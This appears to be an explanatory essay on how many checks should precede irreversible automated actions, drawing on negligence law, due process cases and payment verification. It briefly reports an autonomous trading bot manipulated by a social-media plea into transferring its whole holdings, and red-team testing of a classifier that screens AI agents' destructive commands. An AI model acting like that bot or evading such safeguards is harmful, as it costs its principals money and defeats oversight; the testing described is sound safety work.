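# How Much Verification Should Come Before a High-Stakes Automated Action

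## What does it mean to ask how many checks an action needs?

Verification means finding out whether an action is mistaken, usually before it takes effect, and each step taken to do so is a check. A second bank employee may read over a transfer, an agency may hold a hearing before revoking a licence, and a computer may compare an account number with a name. Laboratory tests, second opinions and managers' approvals are also checks. Checks prevent losses but take time and money. Lawyers and economists have long asked how many checks an action deserves, and judges have produced rules for deciding, including the Hand formula in negligence law and the Mathews test in American due process law.

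The question has grown more pressing as software takes over actions that a person used to confirm. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), a note from a British law firm, describes an AI agent that pays every supplier invoice matching an approved purchase order, without anyone confirming the individual payments. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers a model of why firms move in this direction. In the model, automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while having a human verify the result gets more expensive, because the necessary experts are scarce and the consequences of a mistake take longer to show. Firms respond by deploying systems whose work nobody has verified. This prediction is derived from assumptions rather than measured, but the incentive behind it is easy to recognise.

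### A $5,000 payment

Suppose that a company's automated system is about to send $5,000 to a supplier. Once the money has left, nobody can recall it. There is a 5% chance that the payee's details are wrong, and if they are wrong the company loses the whole sum. (These numbers are inventions for the sake of illustration.) The expected loss from sending the payment without a check is

0.05 × $5,000 = $250.

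The $250 is an average. Each payment either arrives or the full $5,000 is lost. About five out of 100 such payments would be lost, for a total of $25,000, or $250 per payment sent.

The error cost is the probability of a mistake multiplied by the harm it does. The direct cost of a check is the staff time, money, computation and delay it involves. If a clerk rings the supplier and reads the account number back, the direct cost is a few minutes of the clerk's wages, plus whatever the company loses by paying later.

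Payments that cannot be reversed are fairly common. Vixio's *Fed Issues Final Rule On FedNow Transfers* reports that the US Federal Reserve, in the rule for its own instant-payment service, acknowledged that irrevocable payments can be a challenge for the industry. Cryptocurrency payments cannot be reversed either. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its AI incident monitor, describes an autonomous trading bot that received a plea on social media for a small donation and sent the stranger everything it held, tokens worth $441,000.

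Besides sending or checking, the system can decline, which means not taking the action. Declining also has a cost, because the supplier goes unpaid and may charge a late fee or stop delivering. If that cost is below $250 and no check is available, the company does better to decline than to send the money without checking.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, describe AI agents as choosing between proceeding, verifying and declining. Their example is a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. If the agent is about to ship routine printed documents, checking the address again is more trouble than a mistake would be, so it should go ahead. If it is about to ship something valuable, it should confirm the address first, and decline if it cannot. The address, its age and the confidence in it are the same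 in both cases, so how much checking a piece of information needs depends on the stakes of the action as well as on the information itself.

### Two ways for a check to go wrong

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee missed the mistake, and so did a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it. A third employee noticed a problem in the bank's accounts about 90 minutes after the posting, and the bank reversed the entry (Fortune, 2025). The second official's check resulted in a missed error, meaning that it cleared a mistaken action. The opposite failure is a false alarm, in which a check flags a correct action.

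European banks now run a check much like the one the $5,000 payment needs, and it shows how false alarms arise. Since 9 October 2025, a payer's bank in the euro area has had to ask the payee's bank whether the name and account number belong together. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists the possible answers as match, close match, no match and verification not possible. *Verification of Payee* (2025), from Luxembourg's bankers' association, ABBL, reports that 60% of the first checks in that country came back as a match, 19% as a close match, 14% as no match and 7% as not possible.

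A "no match" may mean that the money is going to a fraudster, but it can also have an innocent cause. In *Verification of Payee*, an article for the industry's Euro Banking Association, Kirchmann gives the examples of payers making typing errors, companies trading under several names, and some payment channels cutting long names short. The Luxembourg percentages can't be used to work out a false-alarm rate, because they count the answers given without showing which were mistaken.

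A bank can adjust how strict such a check is. Requiring a letter-for-letter match lets fewer wrong payees through but stops more good payments, and accepting near misses does the reverse. Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, found the same trade-off in trials and compared it to one in statistics. With a sample of fixed size, a researcher can make one kind of error rarer only by making the other more common, but a larger sample reduces both. In a trial, the larger sample corresponds to spending more on finding out the truth, and for the payment it might be the telephone call to the supplier. Making a check stricter therefore differs from adding a check, although both tend to be called "more verification".

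Checks can also be too strict. Posner points out that courts could eliminate wrongful convictions only by convicting nobody. The payment system could likewise avoid missing any errors by declining every payment, but then no supplier would be paid.

Too few checks let mistakes through, while too many add cost and delay and block actions that should have gone ahead. How much they wrongly block has to be measured. French banks had worried that alarming messages would lead customers to abandon good transfers, but Natixis' *Verification of Payee* reports that transfer volume hardly changed in the first weeks.

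When checks pile up, people can stop paying attention to them. Kirchmann warns that clients who see frequent mismatches may ignore later warnings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's AI programming assistant approve 97% of its requests for permission to run a command. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among ordinary ones. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its own automated replacement for these prompts, and the testers were not guarding their own projects, so the exact rates may not carry over to working programmers. The decline is still a reason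 to doubt that people will review existing requests as carefully when more are added.

### Posner's sum

In the economic study of legal procedure, Posner, then a law professor, set the goal of minimising the sum of error costs and direct costs. Direct costs included the time of lawyers, judges, jurors and witnesses, as well as paper, courthouse upkeep and telephone service, and he called them "just as real" as the costs of error. It follows that society should not, in general, spend an extra dollar on procedure to reduce error costs by 50 or even 99 cents. Likewise, a company that spends $100 of staff time to take $99 off the $250 loses a dollar. Under this marginal rule, a check is worth adding only if it saves more in error cost than it adds in direct cost.

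The error cost has to include both kinds of mistake, letting a wrong action through and stopping a right one. Klerman (2015), in *The Economics of Civil Procedure*, a review of the field that Posner's article started, explains the effects of each in lawsuits. When courts fail to hold careless people liable, people have less financial reason to be careful, and there are more accidents. When courts hold blameless firms liable, and some lines of business attract such judgments more than others, the judgments act like a tax, and firms do less of something useful. In the payment example, the comparable harm falls on the company and its supplier when a check stops a correct transfer. If the company counts only misdirected money as error cost, it will check too much.

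Posner applies this reasoning to whether a person who faces deportation, or the loss of a licence or a security clearance, should get a hearing like a trial. He first considers how much more likely a wrong decision becomes without the hearing, which depends on whether the case turns on facts that hearings are good at establishing. He multiplies this increase by the harm of a wrong decision and compares the result with the cost of the hearing, which he expects will often be low. Here, minimising costs is an argument for more procedure, although it is sometimes assumed to mean cutting procedure.

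Weighing direct costs against error costs can also justify fewer checks. In 2007 and 2009 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges the power to dismiss a lawsuit as implausible before discovery, the expensive exchange of evidence between the parties. The court openly accepted that some good cases would be dismissed in order to avoid discovery in weak ones. Klerman surveys a good deal of careful research on the two rulings and concludes that none of it really answers whether direct costs fell by more than error costs rose.

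The gap is typical. Posner expected such inquiries to yield little better than "crude approximations", and Klerman notes that empirical work has concentrated on direct costs and largely neglected error costs. Companies probably have the same gap, because they know what a reviewer earns but don't record the losses that were avoided. A deeper difficulty is that adding up these costs works only if every consequence has a price, at least in principle. Klerman mentions the criticism that this approach tends to leave out values such as dignity and participation.

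### How many, which, and who decides

Disputes about the number of checks are often about something else, such as which checks to use. At Citigroup, two people approved the same transaction, and the person who caught the mistake had noticed a problem in the accounts. If the details for the $5,000 payment came from a forged invoice, the payment will match the invoice however many times a clerk compares them. Calling the supplier on a number the company already had might expose the forgery at once. Knowing that an action passed two checks is of little use without knowing what each check could have found.

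Posner gives a reason to treat who decides as a separate question. An agency that both prosecutes people and judges them gains from successful prosecutions, while the innocent people it punishes bear the harm. Without outside review, it will accept more wrongful findings than society should want. Adding steps inside the agency would not change its incentives. Posner's remedy is to let a court review the agency's findings of fact. He was wary of purely formal fixes because his earlier study had found no evidence that formally separating an agency's prosecutors from its judges made its judgments less biased.

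The European payee check deliberately splits the roles. The payee's bank compares the name with its records and, as Kirchmann explains, is liable for its answer. The payer then decides whether to send the money. Dividing the roles is a bigger problem in automated payments. If the firm that runs the system keeps what it saves by skipping a check, and its customer bears the $5,000 loss, the firm can correctly minimise its own costs and still check far less than it should.

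### One payment, or all of them

The telephone call to the supplier is a case-level check because it examines one decision before it takes effect. A system-level check tests or audits the process that produces many decisions. Anthropic uses both for its programming assistant. The case-level check is an automated classifier that looks at each command before it runs and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

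The experiment with the planted commands was system-level. It measured how often human approval and the classifier each caught those commands, which gave Anthropic a basis for choosing which of the two should screen all later commands. It did not protect any customer's files at the time. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, attack the classifier with made-up harmful actions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

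A company pays for a case-level check every time it makes a payment, but it can spread the cost of one audit over every payment that follows. It also needs something like an audit to get the 5% used in the arithmetic, and the obvious source is a count of how many payee records turned out to be wrong in the past. That count doesn't show whether the record for the supplier now waiting for $5,000 is wrong. To find that out, someone has to check this payment before the money goes.

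## What does the Hand formula say about one more precaution?

If a company sends $5,000 to the wrong account and the person who lost the money sues, a court may have to decide whether the company was careless not to check the details first. Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by taking too little care. The Hand formula is the best-known attempt to state how much care is enough. It compares the burden of taking a precaution with the expected harm of going without it. A precaution is anything that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as a check or a stronger rope.

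### A barge with nobody aboard

The formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The case concerned the Anna C, a barge that sank in New York Harbor in January 1944 with a cargo of flour. The Conners Marine Company owned the barge and had hired it out to a railroad, along with a bargee to look after it.

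The Anna C lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied outside her. A tug came to fetch a barge from the next pier, and its crew had to cast off a line joining the barges at the two piers. A strong north wind was blowing, so the tug's captain told a deckhand and a harbormaster to make sure first that the Anna C's group was secure. They adjusted the ropes until they were satisfied, then cast off the line. Almost at once the ropes between the Anna C and the pier gave way, and all six barges drifted downriver. The Anna C struck a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near her bottom. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. Her bargee had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke away.

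The other companies in the case wanted Conners to bear part of the loss. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the court's opinion, went through a century of rulings on absent bargees and found no general rule. He thought that there could be none, because an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge will break away, the gravity of the injury if she does, and the burden of adequate precautions. He called these P, L and B. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

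B < P × L.

Hand did not put a number on any of the formula's terms. He considered the danger substantial because crews were constantly moving barges during short January days and in the rush of wartime, and some could be expected to do it carelessly. On the burden, he wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison" and that the man had to go ashore at times. The court held only that Conners should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse. This bargee had no real excuse and invented one. The court left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

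Conners still recovered in full for the damage from the collision, since the deckhand and the harbormaster would have ignored any protest from the bargee about the ropes. But it had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking, because a bargee on board would have gone below, found the hole and called for help.

### Comparing the cost with the improvement

The court's division of the damages shows an ambiguity in the formula. Hand defined P as the chance that the barge would break away, but a bargee on board would have reduced the loss afterwards without changing that chance. A precaution should therefore be judged by how much it reduces P × L, and this reduction can be much less than the whole product.

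Suppose a verification check that costs $200 would catch half of the mistakes in payments like the $5,000 one. Without the check, the expected loss (P × L) is $250. That is more than the $200 burden (B), so on a literal reading of the formula, the company is negligent if it skips the check. But the check would reduce the expected loss by only $125, which is less than it costs.

Posner avoided this problem by considering a firm that can buy any quantity of safety equipment. The benefit of one more unit is the number of accidents it prevents multiplied by the cost of an accident. Total costs are lowest when the firm buys equipment until this benefit equals the price of a unit.

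The same reasoning gives the marginal rule for checks. Let P(n) be the probability of harm with n precautions in place, each costing B. The total expected cost is

C(n) = n × B + P(n) × L.

Adding one more precaution changes the total by

C(n + 1) − C(n) = B − [P(n) − P(n + 1)] × L.

The total falls, and the precaution is worth adding, if

B < [P(n) − P(n + 1)] × L.

This is Hand's inequality with the fall in probability replacing the probability. If a precaution reduces the size of the loss instead, as the bargee would have done, the right-hand side becomes the fall in P × L. Stopping at the first precaution that fails the test is safe only if each one achieves less than the one before. For example, a company that assessed an alarm and someone to answer it separately would reject both, because the alarm is useless without the person.

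### Three reviewers for one payment

Suppose the company can hire people to review the payment details at $20 each. Each reviewer misses 10% of errors and never stops a correct payment. Their misses are independent, meaning that an error one reviewer missed is no harder than any other for the next to spot. One reviewer reduces the chance of a wrong payment from 5% to 0.5%, two to 0.05%, and three to 0.005%.

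| Reviewers | Remaining error cost | Saved by the latest reviewer | Spent on reviewers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $250.00 | – | $0 | $250.00 |
| 1 | $25.00 | $225.00 | $20 | $45.00 |
| 2 | $2.50 | $22.50 | $40 | $42.50 |
| 3 | $0.25 | $2.25 | $60 | $60.25 |

The second reviewer saves $22.50 for $20 and is just worth having. The third saves $2.25 for the same $20, so the company should stop at two.

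A manager who compares total cost with total savings will reach a different answer. Three reviewers cost $60 and save $249.75, but $225 of that saving comes from the first reviewer alone. The totals show that three reviewers are better than none, but the company needs to know whether three are better than two. Comparing totals would also justify as many as twelve reviewers, who would cost $240 and save almost $250, even though the last nine would cost $180 and save about 25 cents between them.

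The choice between one reviewer and two is close. If 4% of payee details are wrong instead of 5%, the second reviewer saves only $18 and is no longer worth $20. At the 5% rate, a second reviewer is worthwhile for payments above about $4,444 and a third for payments above about $44,444, so each additional reviewer requires a payment ten times as large. These figures hold only if the reviewers make errors independently. If they all read the same forged invoice, they may share an error, and the second will save less than the table shows.

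### Paying for only part of the harm

So far the company has been protecting its own money. In his 1973 article, Posner considered a firm whose accidents injure strangers, people it could not practically have contracted with. Safety devices that protect them cost the firm money and earn it nothing unless the law makes it pay for the accidents. The firm would buy the right number of them if courts never made mistakes, but courts sometimes fail to hold a firm liable when they should. The firm therefore discounts the benefit of each device by its chance of escaping liability, and buys too few.

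In the reviewer example, suppose the company is paying out a client's money, and the client bears any loss unless a court orders the company to repay it. If the company expects to pay for 80% of losses, the second reviewer is worth 0.8 × $22.50 = $18 to it, less than the $20 a reviewer costs, so it hires only one. The company and the client together are then only $2.50 worse off per payment than if it had hired two. If the company expects to pay for 5% of losses, even the first reviewer is worth just $11.25 to it, so it hires nobody. Their combined cost per payment is then $250, compared with $42.50 with two reviewers.

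Courts also make mistakes in the other direction, but Posner concluded that these would not fully cancel out the effect and that firms would still, on balance, take too little care. When victims exaggerate their injuries, the mistakes do offset it to some extent, because each accident costs the firm more and it has more reason to prevent accidents. But if someone invents an accident or blames the wrong firm, better equipment would not have prevented the claim. At most, it might help the firm defend itself.

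Victims may make up part of the shortfall. A client who expects to recover only 80% of a loss has some reason to check the account number himself. Posner thought this might leave only a slight overall loss. But he assumed that the law had already placed liability on whoever could prevent the accident most cheaply, and in that case the client's precautions cost more than the company's precautions they replace.

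### Can anyone do the sum?

Hand himself came to doubt that anyone could calculate with his formula. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (Hand, 1949), a truck skidded at night on a frozen stretch of Vermont road and injured a passenger. Hand restated the formula, then wrote that the care required is the only factor anyone can ever quantify, and often not even that. The possible injuries vary too much to estimate, and statistics on probability "never are" available. He called attempts at such calculations "illusory", useful at most for drawing attention to whichever factor decides the case. He then used the formula in that way. The passenger could recover only for gross negligence, which differs from ordinary negligence in the size of the risk, so Hand considered the probability alone. He judged that the truck had a slight chance of leaving the road and ruled for the driver.

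Other judges have rarely used the formula. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, found 57 federal appeals court opinions that cited *Carroll Towing* up to July 2002. Of these, 25 came from the court Posner had joined, and he or a like-minded colleague wrote almost all of those 25. Juries almost never hear of the formula. Hand mentioned it in only eleven opinions during five decades as a judge, and according to Wright he never used it to decide whether someone had been negligent. Wright adds that Hand essentially abandoned it in *Moisan*. That goes a little far, since Hand still used the factors to organise his reasoning, but he had clearly given up on the arithmetic.

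His doubts matter less for a company that sends thousands of similar payments. It can count how many went wrong and plant false details to measure how many its reviewers catch. Rough numbers may also be good enough, because a wrong choice costs little when the decision is close. If the true error rate is 4% and the company hires a second reviewer anyway, it wastes $2 per payment. Rare or unfamiliar actions are harder to judge, because an estimate of P might be wrong by a factor of a hundred. They are even harder to judge if the loss would be catastrophic.

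Money is also a poor measure of some harms. In *Moisan*, Hand described negligence as an "incommensurable subject-matter" to which courts had to apply a quantitative test. Posner's method requires putting a price on the consequences, which is easy for a lost payment but much harder for a death. One reply is that any decision to stop checking implies a price. The third reviewer would prevent 4.5 losses in every 10,000 payments, for $20 per payment. A company that does without that reviewer is treating each loss as worth less than $44,444 to prevent, even if nobody has worked out the figure. If the loss is an injury, stating the figure at least lets others object that it is too low, though they may still object to weighing injuries against money at all.

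Wright's deeper objection is that the person who must take a precaution is often not the person it protects. The formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, regardless of who gets the benefit and who bears the risk. He argues that most people think it wrong to expose others, merely for one's own benefit, to substantial risks they have not accepted, even if the benefit is larger than the expected harm. *Carroll Towing* was an easy case in this respect because the barge that Conners left unattended to save itself trouble was its own.

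In the payment example, a company with two reviewers has met the marginal rule. One payment in 2,000 will still go astray, and if the money belonged to a client, the client bears the $5,000 loss because the company was not negligent. Strict liability, which makes a firm pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, would move that loss to the company. The company still would not hire a third reviewer, since compensating the client would be cheaper on average.

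Another standard might require the third reviewer. The *Restatement of Torts* of 1934, an influential statement of American accident law, contains an early version of the balancing test. Wright believes its drafters intended a stricter test, which would excuse the risks of a valuable activity only if they were not too serious and had been reduced as far as possible without significantly impairing the activity's benefits. Spending another $20 on a $5,000 payment would hardly stop the company from paying its suppliers, so under this test it might have to hire the third reviewer. Wright and Posner disagree about whether a precaution that costs more than it saves can still be a duty.

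### AI safeguards

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts examine how an AI system works for evidence of whether the people behind it were at fault, and they use the Hand formula to judge its safeguards. B is the burden of safeguards such as content filters, human oversight, or a ban on the system launching certain other AI agents. Estimates of the probability of harm (P) and its size (L) come partly from the system's own records, because many commercial systems score their outputs for risk or log warnings about them. A developer whose own logs contained a warning could not credibly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

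Mukherjee and Chang consider such a developer's position weaker than that of the tugboat operators in an earlier opinion by Hand, because the operators had no radios to receive weather warnings, while the developer had the warning and ignored it.

Such logs would supply some of the statistics that Hand lacked. But a risk score of 0.9 can't be read as a 90% chance of harm unless someone has checked earlier scores against what happened. The score also doesn't measure how much another safeguard would reduce the risk, which must be known to apply the marginal rule. Experiments such as Anthropic's test with planted commands come closer to measuring that reduction.

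Human oversight needs this kind of measurement as much as software does. An article in Harvard's JOLT Digest warns that a person who cannot meaningfully control an AI system may become a "liability sponge" for its defects. Such an overseer adds to the burden of precaution (B) but does little to reduce the probability of harm (P).

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes a negligence standard that doesn't use B. An AI system would be negligent if it caused injuries at a higher rate than all the people and AI systems doing the same thing, taken together. Diamantis thinks that comparing AI only with people would make the standard too lenient, and that many fields have too few AI systems to compare with one another. For self-driving cars, the baseline would be accidents per mile driven. In an interview about a draft, Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard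 for AI*, he accepted that if a car's accident rate was below the baseline, its maker would owe nothing even if the car malfunctioned and killed someone.

This standard is easier to apply than Hand's because it requires only accident counts, but it can give the opposite answer. Suppose people and automated systems together misdirect 1% of payments. A system that misdirects 0.5% would pass even if its owner had refused to buy a $1 check that would have caught most of the remaining errors, while one that misdirects 2% would fail even if no affordable check could have improved it. Once a firm is well below the baseline, it has no legal reason to add another precaution until other firms catch up. The baseline would then fall, and Diamantis counts this gradual tightening as an advantage. A standard based on how often injuries happen also gives little weight to how severe they are.

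No court appears to have decided an AI case by weighing B against P × L, though a lower-court ruling may have gone unnoticed. Mukherjee and Chang's closest example is *Garcia*, in which a court refused to dismiss claims against the provider of an AI chatbot and considered features of its design, including a lack of age checks. They see this as a sign that courts are starting to reason as they propose. But refusing to dismiss the claims only allowed them to go ahead, so the court did not have to work out what age checks would have cost or how much harm they would have prevented.

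Some scholars think existing law will cope with AI. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the common assumption that AI is uniquely disruptive to liability law, and Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that ordinary negligence and product liability rules can usually handle AI without new statutes. Dickinson acknowledges that these rules are harder to apply when nobody can trace an accident to a particular mistake. A self-driving car might swerve to avoid a nonexistent obstacle because of a coding choice, poor training data or an unforeseen interaction between its parts. If nobody can tell which, a court cannot identify the precaution whose cost and effect it is supposed to compare.

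Developers have little guidance on what a court would expect of them. According to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, there is no single federal standard of care for AI, and courts will probably assemble one from a patchwork of sources. Ramakrishnan (2026), a tort scholar at Yale, argues that the most advanced AI systems urgently need regulation that empowers government bodies or neutral experts to investigate and reduce the risks before anyone is harmed.

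## How does due process law decide which checks must come first?

In negligence cases, courts judge whether someone should have taken a precaution, but American courts also decide which checks a government must carry out before it acts. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution forbid the federal government and the states to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and judges decide what that requires for each kind of decision. Often both sides agree that a person should get a hearing but disagree over whether officials must hold it before they stop a payment or can hold it afterwards.

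### A hearing before the welfare stops

New York City welfare recipients sued over how the city ended their benefits. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), Justice Brennan held for the US Supreme Court that the city had to give recipients an evidentiary hearing before cutting them off. Such a hearing is close to a trial. The recipient gets timely notice with reasons, can question hostile witnesses and speak in person, and may bring a lawyer. An impartial official then decides based only on the evidence presented at the hearing and states the reasons for the decision.

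The Supreme Court already did some balancing in this ruling, reasoning that how much procedure a recipient is owed depends on how badly the loss would hurt and on whether the interest in avoiding it outweighs the government's interest in a quick decision. The loss was extreme for people on welfare, because a wrongful cut-off could take away "the very means by which to live" while they waited for a decision. Letters were a poor substitute for a hearing because many recipients could not write effectively or pay someone to do it for them, and because their cases often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth.

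*Goldberg* led to many lawsuits. *Dialogic Due Process* (Parkin, 2019) describes how judges then required more or different procedures in school discipline, deportation, family law and public employment. The new procedures came mainly from litigation rather than from the agencies' own initiative. Requiring something like a trial before every such decision would have been extremely expensive, and in 1976 the Court explained how to tell which decisions needed one.

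### Eldridge's disability benefits

George Eldridge began receiving Social Security disability benefits in 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain, and doctors later found that he also had diabetes. In March 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that he was no better. The agency obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, then told him by letter that it had tentatively concluded he was no longer disabled. It gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence to establish his disability. The agency confirmed its decision, and in July the Social Security Administration told him that his payments would end that month.

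Eldridge could have asked the agency to reconsider, then gone to a hearing before an administrative law judge, and finally to court. If he had won at any stage, he would have received the missing payments. But more than a year typically passed between the cut-off and a decision after a hearing. He sued instead, arguing that *Goldberg* entitled him to a hearing before the cut-off, and two lower courts agreed.

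The Supreme Court did not. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, held that the existing procedure was enough and that no evidentiary hearing had to come before the cut-off. To reach that result he set out three factors, which became the Mathews test:

- "the private interest that will be affected by the official action";
- "the risk of an erroneous deprivation of such interest through the procedures used", together with the "probable value, if any, of additional or substitute procedural safeguards";
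- the government's interest, including "the function involved" and the "fiscal and administrative burdens" of the extra or substitute procedure.

These closely match the terms of the marginal Hand formula, under which a precaution is worth adding if B < [P(n) − P(n + 1)] × L.

| Mathews factor | Marginal rule | In Eldridge's case |
|---|---|---|
| Private interest | L | Going without income until a hearing |
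| Risk of error and value of another safeguard | P(n) − P(n + 1) | Wrongful cut-offs that an earlier hearing would prevent |
| Government's interest | B | More hearings, and benefits paid to ineligible people in the meantime |

Powell avoided the ambiguity in Hand's wording by including the value of the extra safeguard as well as the risk of error. The government's interest covers more than the direct cost of a check. In Eldridge's case, it included the cost of delaying correct benefit cut-offs, since the government would rarely recover what it had paid to ineligible people during the delay.

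Powell did not write an inequality or say how much each factor should weigh. He accepted that the benefit of another safeguard may at some point be "outweighed by the cost", but added that financial cost alone does not control the answer. *Parameterizing Mathews versus Eldridge* (Chandler, 2011) turns the test into an interactive model that searches for the lowest total cost, counting wrongful cut-offs, wrongful payments and the procedures themselves. Under Chandler's starting settings, a slightly more accurate set of procedures has a higher total cost than a less expensive set. The government also does best to leave a safety margin by acting only when a person appears to be well past the cutoff for losing a benefit. When Chandler made wrongful cut-offs less costly, wrongful payments more costly and one of the procedures free, the government did best to act before the person appeared to reach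 the cutoff. The settings are invented, but they show that an agency can also protect people by demanding stronger evidence before it acts, an option that tends to be overlooked in lawsuits over hearings.

### How Powell weighed them

Powell distinguished Eldridge's private interest from that of the recipients in *Goldberg*. Welfare goes only to the poor, while a disabled worker may have savings, a working spouse or a private pension. Powell conceded that the difference "can be overstated". Someone who qualifies for disability benefits is by definition unable to work, so they cannot replace the benefits with a temporary job. According to government figures, the median liquid assets of a disabled worker's family were $940 in 1965. Powell still thought the need was likely to be less than in *Goldberg*, and he noted that a worker who lost benefits could turn to food stamps and state or local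 welfare.

Powell also expected a hearing to achieve less, because whether someone is disabled depends mostly on medical reports, X-rays and laboratory tests, which a doctor can explain as well in writing as in person. Before it stopped payment, the agency asked specific questions, told recipients which evidence it was relying on, let their representatives see the file and accepted written replies. Some cases would depend on a person's honesty, but Powell wrote that the rules should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

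He left the costs vague. The two sides had submitted widely varying estimates, and he said only that the burden "would not be insubstantial". He expected most recipients to demand a hearing if their benefits continued until it was over, and noted that this might leave less money for people who deserved help.

Brennan dissented, joined by Justice Marshall. He called it speculative to say that disabled workers would suffer only a limited loss. Congress had provided these benefits without requiring proof of financial need, which Brennan took to mean that Congress had presumed the need. He also noted that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure, that their furniture had been repossessed, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

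An average can be right even when some families suffer far more, so those facts don't refute a rule based on averages, but they do affect how to calculate the average. If most families whose benefits are wrongly cut off manage and a few lose their homes, those few may account for much of the total harm, and a court that pictures the typical family will set L too low. Back pay, which Powell relied on to limit the loss, would not by itself undo a foreclosure.

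### Three reversal rates

Organisations supporting Eldridge argued that the agencies made too many mistakes. Among people who appealed after losing at reconsideration, 58.6% won. The government instead divided reversals by all denials of benefits, including those nobody appealed, which gave a reversal rate of 12.2%. About three-quarters of those reversals came at reconsideration, where the median wait was only two months. Without them, the rate was 3.3%.

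Powell called such statistics relevant but "certainly not controlling". A recipient could submit new evidence at every stage, and in 30% to 40% of appealed cases the new submissions had led to another medical examination. The agency might therefore have judged the earlier evidence correctly even when its decision was reversed.

That is a good reason not to blame the agency's staff, but a weaker one to doubt the value of an earlier hearing. If the appeal prompts people to get a new examination, a hearing before the cut-off might have brought the same evidence to light while they were still being paid. Some of the new evidence would have concerned later changes in their health, though, and nobody seems to have separated it from the rest.

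The choice among the three rates also depends on how many people would ask for a hearing, because the government pays for each one it holds. Suppose that a hearing costs $500, a figure invented for illustration, and would reach the same result before the cut-off as after it. If only the people who now appeal asked for one, 58.6% of hearings would prevent a long wrongful cut-off, at a cost of about $850 for each one prevented. If everyone asked, only about 3.3% of hearings would do so, at a cost of about $15,000 for each one prevented. The $15,000 figure is somewhat too high, because the 3.3% leaves out eligible people who gave up without appealing. Powell's argument therefore depended heavily on his prediction that most people would ask, and he had no data to support it.

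### Chicago's parking tickets

In 1990 Chicago made parking violations civil matters instead of minor crimes. Drivers could contest a ticket by mail or in person before a private lawyer the city hired part-time as a hearing officer. The police officer who wrote the ticket did not have to attend, because the ticket counted as evidence. A group of drivers sued, claiming a right to question the officer. In *Van Harken v. City of Chicago*, Posner (1997), then chief judge of the federal appeals court in Chicago, rejected the claim and did the calculation that Powell had not done.

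The city issued 4 million parking tickets a year. Drivers challenged 5% of them, or 200,000, and a third of those, about 67,000, led to oral hearings. Posner supposed that if officers had to attend, twice as many drivers would ask for a hearing, hoping the officer would not turn up, and that officers would miss half of the hearings. That would leave about 67,000 hearings with an officer present. At two hours each, the requirement would take 134,000 police hours a year, equivalent to 67 full-time officers.

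For the benefit, he took an average fine of $55. He supposed that hearing officers wrongly found drivers liable 5% of the time and that the police officer's presence would halve this to 2.5%. The average saving was

0.025 × $55 = $1.38,

which he called trivial. He admitted that the calculations were "inexact, to say the least", but thought they confirmed what was fairly obvious without them.

The $1.38 is the benefit at one hearing, while the 134,000 hours are the police time the whole city would spend in a year, so comparing them directly makes the benefit look too small. Over the 67,000 hearings an officer would attend each year, the benefit is about $92,000, or about 69 cents for each police hour. No city can hire a police officer for 69 cents an hour, so Posner's conclusion still holds on his own assumptions.

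The 5% error rate was a guess, so it is worth seeing what happens when it changes.

| Effect of the officer's attendance | Saved per hearing | Saved per police hour |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fall from 5% to 2.5% (Posner) | $1.38 | $0.69 |
| Errors fall from 5% to zero | $2.75 | $1.38 |
| Errors fall from 50% to 25% | $13.75 | $6.88 |
| Errors fall from 100% to zero | $55.00 | $27.50 |

Posner did not put a price on police time, but the city paid its hearing officers $35 an hour. If a police hour cost the same, the police officer's attendance would cost more than it saved, even in the absurd case in the bottom row. At half that price, attendance would still have to prevent an error in nearly two-thirds of hearings. The conclusion therefore hardly depends on the guess about errors, but it does depend on the assumptions that a wrong finding costs the driver only the fine and that attending takes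 two hours.

Posner counted it as a cost that guilty drivers would go free when the officer failed to appear, but he left out the benefit of innocent drivers being cleared for the same reason. Applying his 5% to those 67,000 hearings adds about $184,000 a year and raises the benefit to about $2 per police hour. He also observed elsewhere in the opinion that if a city fines people at random, they might as well park illegally. The error cost should include that damage to deterrence too, though it seems very unlikely to close the gap.

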